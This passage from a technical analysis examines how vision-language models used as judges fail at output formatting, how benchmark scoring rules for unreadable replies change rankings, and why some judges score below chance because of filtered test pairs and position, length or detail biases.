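Developers could prevent this kind of loss by freezing the language model, which means leaving its parameters unchanged while training the other parts, but this worsens performance on visual tasks. When Beyer and colleagues froze PaliGemma's language model, the results after transfer were significantly worse. They measured performance on tasks with images, so their experiment does not show what happened to the model's handling of text.

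The judges discussed here may have lost their ability to follow instructions during visual training, but this is a hypothesis, because the chart studies do not compare any judge with the language model it was built from. A direct test would send a judge and its original language model the same text-only requests for JSON and count the valid replies. A second test would train two copies of a model on the same images and answers, but state the required output format in only one copy's prompts. If that copy kept its ability to follow formats and the other lost it, the cause would be the training data rather than visual training itself.

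Chu and colleagues provide half of such a comparison. They tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, to score videos, using a prompt that specified the JSON format in both training and use. The training objective covered the field names and punctuation as well as the scores. In their main test, every reply from the tuned model was valid. But they didn't train a copy without the format instructions or report how often the original model returned valid JSON.

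### Longer formats and longer explanations

A complicated format gives a judge more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose a reply needs k formatting tokens, such as brackets, commas and field names, and the judge gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole reply is valid with probability p<sup>k</sup>. With p = 0.995, a reply with 20 such tokens would be valid 90% of the time, and one with 60 would be valid 74% of the time.

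The way a program picks each token also affects the error rate. At a temperature of 1, it draws tokens at random in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, so a wrong bracket with a probability of 1% appears about once in a hundred draws. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the most probable token, so these rare errors disappear. Laskar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in the October 2025 chart tests and 0, where a model supported it, in their later multilingual benchmark, so it is hard to compare format adherence between the two.

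LLaVA-Critic-7B followed the single-verdict format 99.57% of the time, but it never succeeded when the chart prompt requested two verdicts as an array of two objects. Random slips can't account for this, because doubling the opportunities for error would still have left a success rate of about 99.1% (0.9957²). The complete failure suggests that the model made the same error in every reply, such as adding a paragraph of prose after the array.

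The experiment shows that the combined prompt caused failures, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the nested format, because the prompt also added a criterion and dropped the instruction to write only JSON. A cleaner test would keep the single criterion and ask for the verdict inside an array of one object. Tuning Qwen2-VL-2B on 2,827 examples of the combined task nearly doubled its format adherence, so even a 2-billion-parameter model can largely learn the format.

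A judge can also make its JSON reply invalid by quoting words from an image in its explanation, because a double quotation mark ends a piece of text in JSON unless a backslash comes before it. In one example that Laskar and colleagues present as a correct response, the judge chooses answer A and explains that answer B mentions an inscription reading "WATSON BOWL". As printed, the inner quotation marks have no backslashes, so a strict JSON parser would reject the reply. The backslashes may have disappeared in typesetting, but judges can still make this error, particularly with charts, signs and documents, where explanations often quote text.

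A long explanation may also reach the token limit before the judge closes the JSON object. In the October 2025 chart tests, the researchers limited replies to 300 tokens but did not count how many were truncated, so truncation is only a possible cause of some failures there.

Truncation is more likely to cut off a score when the explanation comes first. Chu and colleagues ask for seven scores, each preceded by an explanation of up to 45 words, and allow their tuned judge up to 1,024 tokens. At full length, the explanations total 315 words, so a 300-token limit would cut off the reply before the last score.

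### Judging in 25 languages

Prompts in other languages could also cause failures. A judge might translate the field names, writing "gagnant" instead of "winner" in French, and the parser would not find the field it needs. It might also use that language's quotation marks instead of the ones JSON requires. Some languages need more tokens for the same content, so an explanation in one of them would reach the token limit sooner.

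*Lost in Translation* (Laskar et al., April 2026) introduced MM-JudgeBench, which offers some evidence. The benchmark has more than 60,000 pairs in 25 languages, about half on general images and half on charts. Gemini-3-Pro translated the questions and candidate answers from English, and a person checked any translation that scored below 0.75 on an automatic quality measure. The researchers also had about 200 samples translated back into English, and a reviewer rated 0.5% of them as bad.

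They tested 22 models, 15 of them open, with sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters among the open ones. The judges had to use the JSON format from the umbrella example, and the researchers counted any reply that their program could not parse as wrong. They report format adherence for the part on general images:

- Most of the proprietary models followed the format every time. The lowest was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, at about 98%.
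- Almost all open models with more than 2 billion parameters exceeded 95%. The best of them, Gemma-3-12B, reached 99.84%.
- Models below 2 billion parameters fell below 90%. By its name, only one of the models on the list, InternVL-3.5-1B, is that small.
- LLaVA-Critic-7B, the only open model in the test trained specifically as a judge, reached 69.3%.

These figures are averages over all the languages, so they do not show whether other languages caused more failures than English. They can still limit how high the failure rate in any one language could be. Gemma-3-12B broke the format in 0.16% of its replies. Even if all those failures had occurred in one of 25 equally large language sets, they would have affected only 4% of the replies in that language. A judge with 95% adherence has enough failures to fill an entire language set, so its average sets no such limit.

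LLaVA-Critic-7B's low format adherence probably has little to do with language. On the earlier English chart tests, its adherence was 99.7%. If it had been as high in English here, the average for the other 24 languages would have been about 68%. English accuracy should then have been far higher than the rest, and above 70% if replies in the wrong format earned nothing and the judge was equally good in every language. In fact, its accuracy was 50.1% in English and 49.5% on average, and its best language was Kazakh, the worst for most of the other judges.

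Laskar and colleagues conclude that specialised training can weaken a judge's ability to follow instructions. The way LLaVA-Critic-7B handled the array format fits this conclusion, but they inferred it from that model alone and did not test the model LLaVA-Critic-7B was made from. Other changes since the chart tests included different field names, different kinds of images and the removal of ties.

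The benchmark also doesn't test fully translated prompts. The printed instruction, including the description of the JSON object, is in English, and only the material to be judged is in another language. In one printed reply, the judge kept the English field names and wrote its explanation in French, which a parser can read. A prompt with French instructions might make a judge more likely to translate the field names too.

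### How far size explains the failures

Model size affects format adherence. The fairest comparison is between models from the same family, because their training is likely to be similar. In *Judging the Judges*, format adherence was 78.9% for Qwen2-VL-2B and 98.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B. All the 7-billion-parameter models in that study exceeded 90%. In MM-JudgeBench, the weakest group of general models was the smallest.

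But the right training can close most of the gap. Tuning on chart judgments raised the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's format adherence to 95.9%, closing 17 of the roughly 20 points between it and the larger model. Format adherence can also vary widely between models of the same size. Phi-3.5-Vision scored 83.3%, about 14 points below the equally large XGen-MM. Idefics-9B did far worse than either.

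Much larger models fail too, as LLaVA-Critic-70B did when the chart prompt asked for two verdicts. In the video-scoring test by Chu and colleagues, three 27-billion-parameter Qwen models returned valid output 99.2%, 100% and 12.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5, a leading proprietary model, did so 74.7% of the time. That task required seven scores for a single video instead of a choice between two answers, and the researchers do not explain the failures. Still, the lowest rate came from Qwen3.8-27B, the newest of the three Qwen models by version number, so a larger or newer model will not necessarily return a readable verdict.

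## How scoring rules treat answers that cannot be read

When some of a judge's replies cannot be read, its measured accuracy depends on how the benchmark scores them. Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two judges.

Let v be the readable rate, the share of pairs for which the parser extracts a verdict, and let a be the accuracy on those verdicts. In a test of N pairs, the judge returns v × N readable verdicts and gets v × a × N of them right. The other (1 − v) × N replies are unreadable. Suppose that ties are not allowed and that A and B are correct equally often.

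In the formulas below, v is the fraction of replies that are readable and a is the fraction of readable verdicts that are correct. A benchmark that counts unreadable replies as wrong divides the number of correct verdicts by the total number of pairs, which gives a score of v × a. A benchmark that excludes unreadable replies divides by the number of readable verdicts, which gives a. Awarding half a point for each unreadable reply gives v × a + (1 − v)/2. Replacing each unreadable reply with a coin flip gives the same score on average as awarding half a point, but adds noise. With 700 unreadable replies in 1,000 pairs, the coin flips alone give the score a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points.

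Suppose Judge X returns a readable verdict on 30% of pairs and is right in 80% of those. Judge Y always returns a readable verdict and is right 55% of the time.

| Scoring of an unreadable reply | Formula | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge with no readable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | v × a | 24% | 55% | 0% |
| Half credit | v × a + (1 − v)/2 | 59% | 55% | 50% |
| Excluded | a | 80% | 55% | no score |

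Judge X loses to Judge Y by 31 points if unreadable replies count as wrong, and wins by 25 if they are left out. Someone who plans to run the judge with this prompt and parser will get 240 correct verdicts per 1,000 pairs from X and 550 from Y, so Y is the better choice. Someone who wants to know whether the model can compare answers will care more about X's 80% accuracy on readable replies, although it covers only 300 of the 1,000 pairs.

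The last column of the table shows how PaliGemma and ChartGemma would have scored under other rules. With half credit and no ties, their zeros would have become 50%, the score of a judge that guesses, so a reader could easily mistake a total format failure for weak judgment. Half credit pulls every score towards 50%, as the formula shows when rewritten as ½ + v × (a − ½). Under exclusion, neither model would have had a score, because the calculation would have divided zero by zero.

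When ties are allowed, half credit for an unreadable answer is more than guessing would earn, because a random choice among the three verdicts is right only a third of the time.

### Asking again until a verdict appears

Another option is to resend the prompt whenever the parser finds no verdict. If each attempt independently has probability v of being readable, the share of pairs with a verdict after k attempts is 1 − (1 − v)<sup>k</sup>. For Judge X, that share rises from 30% after one attempt to 66% after three and 76% after four. If 80% of X's readable verdicts are still correct and the remaining failures count as wrong, X scores 53% with three attempts and 61% with four, so whether it beats Y depends on the limit on attempts.

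Real judges may gain much less from retrying. At a temperature of 0, a judge will usually write the same reply again. Retrying is also useless if the judge always succeeds on 30% of the pairs and always fails on the rest. A program that retries PaliGemma without a limit might never stop. Some released code for AI agents retries a fixed number of times when required text is missing, then passes on the last reply even if the text is still missing.

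Retrying can produce a very different score from exclusion because it changes how much each pair counts. Suppose 500 pairs have short answers and 500 have long ones. For the short pairs, 90% of the judge's replies are readable, and 90% of those are correct. For the long pairs, 10% are readable, and half of those are correct. Exclusion leaves 450 short pairs and 50 long ones, with 430 correct verdicts, so the judge scores 86%. Retrying until every pair has a verdict gives the two groups equal weight, which lowers the score to 70%. It also takes about 5,600 calls to the model instead of 1,000, since each long pair needs ten attempts on average.

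### Rules in published benchmarks

Several of the benchmarks that state a rule count unreadable replies as wrong. Laskar and colleagues did this in their 2025 chart study and again in MM-JudgeBench, a test in 25 languages.

Laddha and colleagues use the same rule for text judges but report the readable rate beside each accuracy. Dividing accuracy by the readable rate gives a, the accuracy on readable verdicts, which sometimes ranks the models differently. When replies could run to 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.4% and Qwen2.5-3B scored 76.9%, but only 95.3% of Qwen3-0.6B's replies were readable, compared with 99.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's. On readable verdicts alone, Qwen3-0.6B leads by 80.1% to 77.0%.

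Three models that always reason before they answer were exempt from the rule for unreadable answers in the test with a limit of 10 tokens. They would have used all 10 before reaching a verdict and scored at or near zero, so the results table shows a dash for them instead. With 8,192 tokens, the same models scored between 83% and 89%.

The study also combined judges into juries of three that decided by majority vote, and it counted a tied vote as unreadable. With only two possible verdicts, a tie requires one vote each way and one unreadable reply, so a format failure by one judge can make the whole jury lose the point.

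The prompt in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for text-only judges, tells the judge to end with A or B. The benchmark's released code gives a reply with neither mark half a point, as if it were a tie. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) reused this prompt with images added, but its description of the setup omits how it scored a reply with neither mark.

That omission makes some of their results hard to interpret. On questions designed to expose social bias, such as whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 20.1%. If unreadable replies counted as wrong, as many as 79.9% of its replies could have been unreadable. If they earned half credit, at most 40.2% could have been unreadable, because a larger share would have raised the score above 20.1% on its own. At least 59.8% of the replies would then have been readable, and most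 of those would have given the wrong verdict. Yasunaga and colleagues favour wrong verdicts as the explanation, saying that some models prefer "rich" or "poor" to the unbiased answer, "unclear".

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) ran each judge five times on every pair, with the answers in random order, and took the majority verdict. Its description of the evaluation settings also has no rule for unreadable replies, and voting increases the rule's effect on scores. In any single run, Judge X has a 24% chance of returning a readable and correct verdict. If the correct answer needs three of the five votes, and unreadable replies count against it, X scores only about 9%. If the vote ignores unreadable replies, a coin flip settles ties, and pairs with no readable vote count as wrong, X scores about 68%. These figures assume that the five runs are independent and that all pairs are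 equally difficult. Real runs at the benchmark's low temperature of 0.2 would be more alike, which would narrow the gap.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues excluded unreadable replies. They compared a version of LLaVA-Critic that graded each answer separately with one that chose between two answers. According to a footnote, they used only pairs for which they could extract grades from the first version, but the footnote does not give the number of pairs left. On these pairs, the grading version scored 52.9% and the pairwise version 47.4%.

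A benchmark can also change its denominator between tasks. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* tests whether judges can tell successful trajectories in a simulated world from failed ones. Its main results for one task cover only "eligible" pairs, while its results for another are conservative estimates over all groups of trajectories. A reader who compared the two sets of figures could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in the judge's performance.

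### Accuracy and F1 in WorldPhy

In results Chu and colleagues published in November 2026, two measures treat the same unreadable replies differently. In WorldPhy, their benchmark for robot videos, the judge marks each of seven criteria as satisfied (1) or violated (0) for each video. If the program can't parse a reply, all seven marks are invalid. The test set has 200 videos, so it has 1,400 human ratings, and each judge evaluated the set three times.

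Accuracy counts every invalid mark as wrong. The other measure is F1, which combines two questions about the criteria that people marked as satisfied: how many of them the judge found, and how often the judge was right when it marked a criterion as satisfied. The formulas are:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / N
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN + u<sub>1</sub>)

TP (true positives) is the number of satisfied criteria that the judge marked as satisfied, and TN (true negatives) is the number of violated criteria that it marked as violated. FP (false positives) counts violated criteria marked as satisfied, and FN (false negatives) counts satisfied criteria marked as violated. N is the total number of ratings. The last term, u<sub>1</sub>, is the number of invalid marks on satisfied criteria.

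Invalid marks on violations, u<sub>0</sub>, do not appear in the F1 formula. An unreadable reply on a violated criterion does not wrongly mark it as satisfied, so it is not a false positive. The judge also misses a true negative, but F1 gives no credit for those. An unreadable reply on a satisfied criterion counts as a false negative, because the judge failed to identify the criterion as satisfied.

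F1 scores an unreadable reply the same as one that marks all seven criteria as violated. Accuracy penalizes unreadable replies more. A judge that marked everything as violated would have an F1 of zero but an accuracy of 43.6%, since 610 of the 1,400 ratings are violations. A judge with no readable replies would score zero on both.

The table below shows five of the nine judges. The last column divides accuracy by the share of valid replies.

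| Judge | Valid replies | F1, all criteria pooled | Accuracy | Accuracy on valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.83% | 16.05% | 6.83% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.67% | 66.67% | 48.10% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.67% | 73.72% | 61.36% | 62.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.00% | 76.12% | 66.83% | 66.8% |
| WorldPhyReward | 100.00% | 78.75% | 73.69% | 73.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks eighth of the nine judges on both published measures, but fourth when only valid replies are scored. If unreadable replies received half credit, it would score 60.8% and rank fifth. WorldPhyReward, the judge that Chu and colleagues trained for this task, ranks first under all of these rules.

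Qwen3.8-27B scores 6.83% mostly because only 77 of its 600 replies were in a valid format. It was right on 53.2% of those 77, which doesn't show good judgment, since a judge that marked every criterion as satisfied would be right 56.4% of the time. The 53.2% is also uncertain because the sample is small and includes repeat runs on the same videos.

The paper uses yet another method when it compares WorldPhyReward with specialised video judges on how well they assess whether a video follows its instruction. It excludes missing scores and calculates correlations over the rest.

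### When readable verdicts are a biased sample

Measuring accuracy only on readable verdicts may not remove the effect of format, because the pairs that get a readable verdict may be the easier ones. A judge that can't tell two answers apart may write a long comparison and reach the token limit before the verdict, or describe both answers without choosing one. It would then fail to return a verdict mostly on pairs it would have got wrong, and accuracy on the remaining pairs would overstate how well it judges.

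The bias can also run the other way, making the value of a too low. In the umbrella example, a judge that reads the chart carefully might quote a label in its explanation and break the JSON with the quotation marks, while a careless judge writes "A is better" and returns valid JSON. The unreadable replies would then include some of the best verdicts.

Statisticians' standard terms for this problem go back to Donald Rubin's work in 1976. Data are missing at random if, among items with the same observed characteristics, whether a value is missing is unrelated to the value itself. If the two are still related among such items, the data are missing not at random. In judging, the observed characteristics might be the language, the type of question and the length of the answers, and the missing value is whether the judge's verdict would have been correct.

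In the example with short and long answers, the judge's readable verdicts were 86% correct, but 90% of them came from short pairs. If length is the only thing that connects readability with accuracy, the data are missing at random, and we can correct the figure. We calculate accuracy separately for each length and weight each result by that length's share of the whole test, which gives ½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%. Unlimited retries would give the same score but require more calls to the model.

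The correction fails if, among the long pairs, the judge instead tends to return a readable verdict only when it detects a clear difference, because the 50 readable long pairs then no longer represent the other 450. The readable verdicts would look the same in either case, so detecting this problem requires information about the unreadable replies.

The comparison of the two LLaVA-Critic versions is weak evidence that such selection happens in practice. The reported gains imply that their shared base model scored 38.2% on the subset with extractable grades. In the main VL-RewardBench results, the same model scored 36.5% on all pairs, averaged over the three task types. If the 38.2% is the same kind of average, the pairs in that subset were slightly easier, although the 1.7-point gap could also come from differences between runs.

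A low readable rate also leaves fewer verdicts to score, which makes the score less precise. Judge X's 80% would rest on 300 verdicts in a test of 1,000 pairs, but on only 30 in a test of 100, where its standard error would be about 7 points. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* uses a similar kind of score, which covers only the cases where a judge correctly accepted a successful trajectory, and sensibly interprets it only when there are enough such cases.

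### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the unreadable replies, it is still possible to say how high or low the judge's accuracy could have been. Let u be the unknown accuracy that the judge would have had on those pairs. Its accuracy over all pairs would then have been:

v × a + (1 − v) × u

Since u must lie between 0 and 1, this total is at least v × a and at most v × a + (1 − v). The lower bound is the total if every unreadable reply would have been wrong, and the upper bound is the total if every one would have been right. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, from around 1990. Its premise is that when values are missing, the data often narrow an answer only to a range, and choosing a single figure within that range requires an assumption that can't be tested with those data.

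Each scoring rule in effect sets a value for u, which amounts to an assumption about verdicts that nobody has seen. Counting unreadable replies as wrong sets u at 0, and giving them half credit sets it at ½. Excluding them sets u equal to a, which assumes that the judge would have done as well on those pairs as on the ones it answered readably.

Judge X's accuracy could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. Judge Y's 55% lies inside that range, so the data do not show which is better. Testing more pairs would not help, because the range has a width of 1 − v, here 70 points, and shrinks only if a larger share of replies (v) is readable. If X's accuracy on readable replies (a) stayed at 80%, v would have to exceed 68.75% for X's lower bound to pass 55%.

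Modest assumptions can narrow the range. If X would have done no worse than guessing on the unreadable pairs, u is at least ½ and the lower bound rises to 59%. If those pairs were no easier for X than the readable ones, u is at most a and the upper bound falls to 80%. These limits equal the scores from half credit and exclusion, and both are higher than Y's 55%. The first assumption is not always safe, because judges do worse than chance on some benchmarks.

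If every reply in WorldPhy had been valid, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy could have been anywhere from 48.1% to 73.4%. WorldPhyReward's 73.7% is just above that range, so format failures alone can't explain its lead, though the margin is far too small to rule out sampling error. GPT-6 Astra's 66.8% falls within the range, so its comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 remains open. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy could have been anywhere from 6.8% to 94.0%, so we can infer almost nothing about its judgment.

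The meaning of these bounds depends on the kind of failure. After a parser miss, a person could check whether the judge's verdict was right. If the judge gave no verdict, u describes what it would have chosen if made to choose, for example by another prompt or a restriction on its output. Different methods could lead to different choices.

### LLaVA-Critic-7B in 25 languages

LLaVA-Critic-7B's result on the general-image part of MM-JudgeBench shows how much can depend on the readable rate, v. The model averaged 49.5% accuracy and 69.3% format adherence, but Laskar and colleagues do not report v. If v equals format adherence, accuracy on readable verdicts is 49.5/69.3, or about 71.4%, and the worst-case bounds are 49.5% and 80.2%.

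The best open model on this part of the benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B, has a published accuracy of 68.8%. This figure is not directly comparable with 71.4%, because some of Qwen's replies may also have been unreadable. Almost all the larger open models had format adherence above 95%. If Qwen3-VL-32B did too, the same assumption puts its accuracy on readable verdicts between 68.8% and 72.4%.

| Scoring of an unreadable reply | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
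|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 49.5% | 68.8% |
| Half credit | 64.9% | 68.8–71.3% |
| Excluded | 71.4% | 68.8–72.4% |
| Worst-case range | 49.5–80.2% | 68.8–73.8% at most |

On these figures, a judge that seems no better than a coin flip could be as good as the best open model in the test. However, the calculation assumes that format adherence equals the readable rate, which may not be true. A parser can often read a reply that breaks the format, as it did for many of Phi-4-mini's replies in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues. If that happened here, v was higher than 69.3% and a was lower than 71.4%. The error could also go the other way, since valid JSON may contain no permitted verdict.

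The earlier test of LLaVA-Critic by Li and colleagues also suggests that 71.4% is too high. This part of MM-JudgeBench contains the original English pairs from VL-RewardBench and translations of them. On the originals, the pairwise version of LLaVA-Critic scored 47.4% with its official prompt, which should have caused few format problems. Li and colleagues used only a subset of the pairs, so the two tests are not identical, but it would be surprising if the judge did 24 points better with an unfamiliar prompt and mostly translated text.

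The results by language also suggest that LLaVA-Critic returned readable verdicts but ignored the quality of the answers. Its position bias averaged 15.8 points and varied greatly between languages, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, while its accuracy stayed around 49.5%, with a standard deviation of less than 2 points. A judge that ignores quality would produce this pattern, because its accuracy over both orders would average 50% however strongly it favoured one position. If nearly a third of the replies were unreadable, the readable rate and the accuracy on readable verdicts would have had to combine to give almost the same score in every language.

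LLaVA-Critic's 49.5% score therefore more likely reflects weak judgment on these pairs than good judgment hidden by bad formatting. If the parser read 95% of the model's replies, the model's accuracy on readable verdicts was 52.1%.

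## Low accuracy when every verdict can be read

A judge can follow the requested format almost perfectly and still score below chance. On the general-image part of MM-JudgeBench, the test in 25 languages, Gemma-3-12B followed the format in 99.84% of replies, the most of any open model, but its average accuracy was 42.0%. Even if every reply in the wrong format had contained a correct verdict, the score would have risen by less than 0.2 points. Format failures therefore explain almost none of its errors, unless Gemma often wrote valid JSON that named neither A nor B.

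Chance probably doesn't explain Gemma's low accuracy either. The test has about 1,250 different pairs, so a judge guessing at random would usually score within about 3 points of 50%. Gemma scored 8 points below 50%. Its accuracy was between 40.7% and 44.4% in all 25 languages, but the languages use translations of the same pairs, so this consistency adds little independent evidence.

Laskar and colleagues averaged accuracy over both orders of the answers. Let R be the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders, W the share on which it is wrong in both, and M the share on which it is right in only one. Accuracy is then R + M/2, and because the three shares add up to 1, W − R = 1 − 2 × accuracy. For Gemma, W − R is 16 percentage points, so it must have preferred the worse answer in both orders on at least 16% of the pairs. Wrong reference labels cannot be the main cause, since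 GPT-5 agreed with the labels 81.3% of the time.

### Pairs chosen because models got them wrong

The English originals of these pairs come from VL-RewardBench, which Li and colleagues designed to be difficult. They began with five collections of labelled answer pairs. Some concerned general questions about images, and others tested for hallucination, where an answer describes something that is not in the image. The filtering had three steps:

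1. Four small models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, a LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) judged each pair three times, with the answers in random order. The majority of the three verdicts counted as the model's decision.
2. The researchers kept only the pairs that all four models had misjudged, which left 3,785.
3. People checked these pairs and removed those with wrong labels, poor images or answers that differed only in style. This left 932 pairs, of which 749 concern hallucination and 183 are general.

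The researchers then added 318 pairs on reasoning questions, which they did not filter by the small models' errors.

Suppose such a filter uses a single judge that is right on 700 of 1,000 pairs and always repeats its verdicts. That judge would score 0% on a benchmark made from its 300 errors. A second judge, also right on 700 of the original pairs, would score 33% if it shared 200 of those errors, and about 70% if its errors were unrelated to the first judge's. A judge that flips coins would score 50%, because its past errors don't predict its next flip. The filter therefore pushes a judge below chance only if the judge repeats its own errors or shares those of the models in the filter.

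Li and colleagues also tested judges on random samples from the same source collections, in the same proportions as in the benchmark.

| Judge | General pairs, filtered | Hallucination pairs, filtered | Reasoning pairs | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | 66.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 32.2% | 20.1% | 57.1% | 66.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 35.6% | 41.1% | 59.0% | 67.3% |

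Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four models used in the filter, so it had already misjudged every filtered pair. It scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs rather than zero, presumably because some of its verdicts changed between runs. Phi-3.5-Vision was not used in the filter but scored only 22.4% on those pairs, so small models evidently share many errors. Some larger models share them too. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 32.8% on the hallucination pairs, and Gemini-1.5-Flash, which was right on 96.0% of the random sample, averaged only 53.7% over the two filtered categories.

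Gemma-3-12B was not part of the filter either, but its other results fit the same explanation. It scored 59.1% on the chart part of MM-JudgeBench and 57.6% on a translated version of Multimodal RewardBench, neither of which went through this filter. The commercial model Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite shows the same contrast, scoring 40.8% on the VL-RewardBench pairs and 60.5% on the Multimodal RewardBench pairs. Laskar and colleagues suggest that the VL-RewardBench pairs are harder because their tasks are more diverse, but that kind of difficulty would only move a judge's accuracy towards 50%, not below it.

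The filter also complicates one of Li and colleagues' main conclusions, that basic perception limits judges more than reasoning does. They inferred this from error rates above 67% on questions about which objects are present or what they are, compared with 41.8% on reasoning. But they used model failures to select the perception pairs and not the reasoning pairs, so a gap would have appeared even if judges were equally good at both.

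Comparing a score on filtered pairs with 50% is misleading, but the score can still be useful for ranking judges. Li and colleagues had six judges pick the best of eight answers to exam questions, and the gain from each judge's choices correlated with its VL-RewardBench score (r above 0.9).

### The same verdict every time

A judge may return a correctly formatted verdict that doesn't depend on the answers. A judge that always declares a tie can score close to zero where ties are rare, which is one possible explanation for Qwen2-VL-2B's 3.0% on chart captions. Always choosing the same letter would have scored 50% on Gemma's test, so it cannot explain Gemma's 42.0%.

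The best evidence on constant verdicts comes from GridWM-Judge, a benchmark whose task differs slightly from pairwise judging. The model sees one series of images at a time, showing an agent moving through a simple grid world, and answers whether the agent succeeded or failed at its task. According to *GridWM-Judge*, an early account that covers 13 models, weaker models relied on near-constant default verdicts. They looked reliable when the researchers changed the wording, the order of the evidence or the appearance of the images, because a judge that ignores the evidence won't react to changes in how it is presented. Stronger models followed events more closely, but irrelevant changes affected their verdicts more.

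The later and fuller account, *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, shows that stronger models also give constant verdicts. It pairs each successful series of images with a failed one, which the simulator produces by making a small change and repeating the same actions. The paired score is the share of pairs for which the judge accepts the success and rejects the failure. The judges saw the images either combined into one storyboard or as separate files.

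| Judge | Successes accepted, storyboard | Successes accepted, separate images | Paired score, storyboard | Paired score, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 59% | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 called nearly everything a failure, and its verdicts were identical for the two image formats. It would have been the best judge in the study if consistency were the only measure. When given a storyboard, Qwen3-32B accepted every success but never rejected the matching failure.

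These figures seem to come from very few cases, since most of the published rates are multiples of one eighteenth. They also depend on the task. In a separate test that gave the judge a reference for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted 75% of the successes and rejected 50% of the failures. A default verdict is therefore better understood as a model's response to a particular prompt and set of images than as a fixed trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results also support this reading, although the prompt wording differed between the two image formats.

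Poor perception can also lower the paired score. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the state of the grid instead of images, its paired score on 98 pairs rose from 46.9% to 76.5%.

### Preferences for a position, a length or a level of detail

Position bias can produce almost any score if the judge sees each pair in only one order. If the better answer comes second in 80% of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 20%. Averaging over both orders raises its score to 50%. A skilled judge with a strong position bias scores between 50% and the accuracy it would have without the bias, so position bias cannot push a two-order average below chance.

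Laskar and colleagues use the usual measure of this bias, the difference in accuracy between the original and reversed orders. It can mislead because it also depends on how often the better answer came first in the original order. If that share is π, a judge that always picks the first answer scores π in the original order and 1 − π in the reversed order. The difference is 60 points when π is 80% and zero when π is 50%, although the judge behaves identically. InternVL-3.5-2B may therefore have been just as biased on charts as on general images, even though the difference was much smaller on charts.

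The same reasoning applies to Gemma, whose difference on the general images was 8.1 points. If a judge's position bias is similar for all pairs, InternVL's difference of 55.9 points on the same images means that the better answer was originally in the same position in at least 78% of the pairs. On a set that unbalanced, Gemma's smaller difference means that its accuracy changed by at most 14 points when the better answer moved. Its average accuracy was 42%, so it stayed below 50% even when the better answer was in its favoured position.

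A preference for long answers works differently because swapping the order of the answers doesn't affect it. If the longer answer is better in only 300 of 1,000 pairs, a judge that always picks the longer one scores 30% in both orders and never contradicts itself. This probably didn't happen on VL-RewardBench, where the better answer is shorter about as often as it is longer. Gemma's reported length bias of 37.6% on these pairs isn't evidence of it either. That figure could be the share of Gemma's errors in which it chose the longer answer, or the share of pairs with a longer wrong answer in which it chose that answer. Either way, Gemma lost most of its points for some other reason.

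A preference for detail is a more plausible explanation. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) call an answer more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, such as by adding facts or context. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They then compared judges' accuracy on pairs where people preferred that answer with their accuracy on pairs where people preferred the other one. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o was 59.0 points more accurate on the first group.

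Let c be the share of pairs in which the more informative answer is the worse one. It was 32% on this benchmark, where GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66.5%. From these figures, its accuracy must have been about 85% on the pairs where detail was a good guide and 26% on the others, which gives this formula for other mixtures:

accuracy = 85% − 59% × c

At c = 50%, the formula gives 56%, close to the roughly 55% that Zou and colleagues found when they balanced the pairs. At c = 75%, it gives 41%. A judge with unchanged skill and habits would fall from above chance to below it because the mix of pairs had changed.

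GPT-4o supplied both the informativeness labels and the verdicts in this example, which may exaggerate its bias, but the gap was also large for other judges, at 40.6 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 60.2 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. Length alone does not explain the gap, because GPT-4o's was still 44.6 points after the lengths of the answers were equalised.

These judges also made little use of the image. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge by only 1 point and raised LLaVA-1.6-34B's by the same amount. In several of Zou and colleagues' examples, a model answers the question correctly when asked directly, then as a judge prefers an answer that contradicts its own. A model whose verdicts are readable can therefore score low because of how it weighs the two answers, even if it perceives the image well enough.

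Nobody has measured this preference for detail in Gemma-3-12B, but it could explain the model's low accuracy on VL-RewardBench. Li and colleagues recorded the type of error for 895 pairs, and 531 of these involve an object that is not in the image. An invented object adds detail, so a judge that favors detail without checking the image will often choose the wrong answer in both orders.

### JudgeBench's rule for two orders

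Some benchmarks show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and give a point only if the two verdicts are consistent, which lowers the score expected from guessing. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested text-only judges on 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A judge earns the point if it picks the correct answer in both orders, or picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. Contradictory verdicts and two ties count as wrong.

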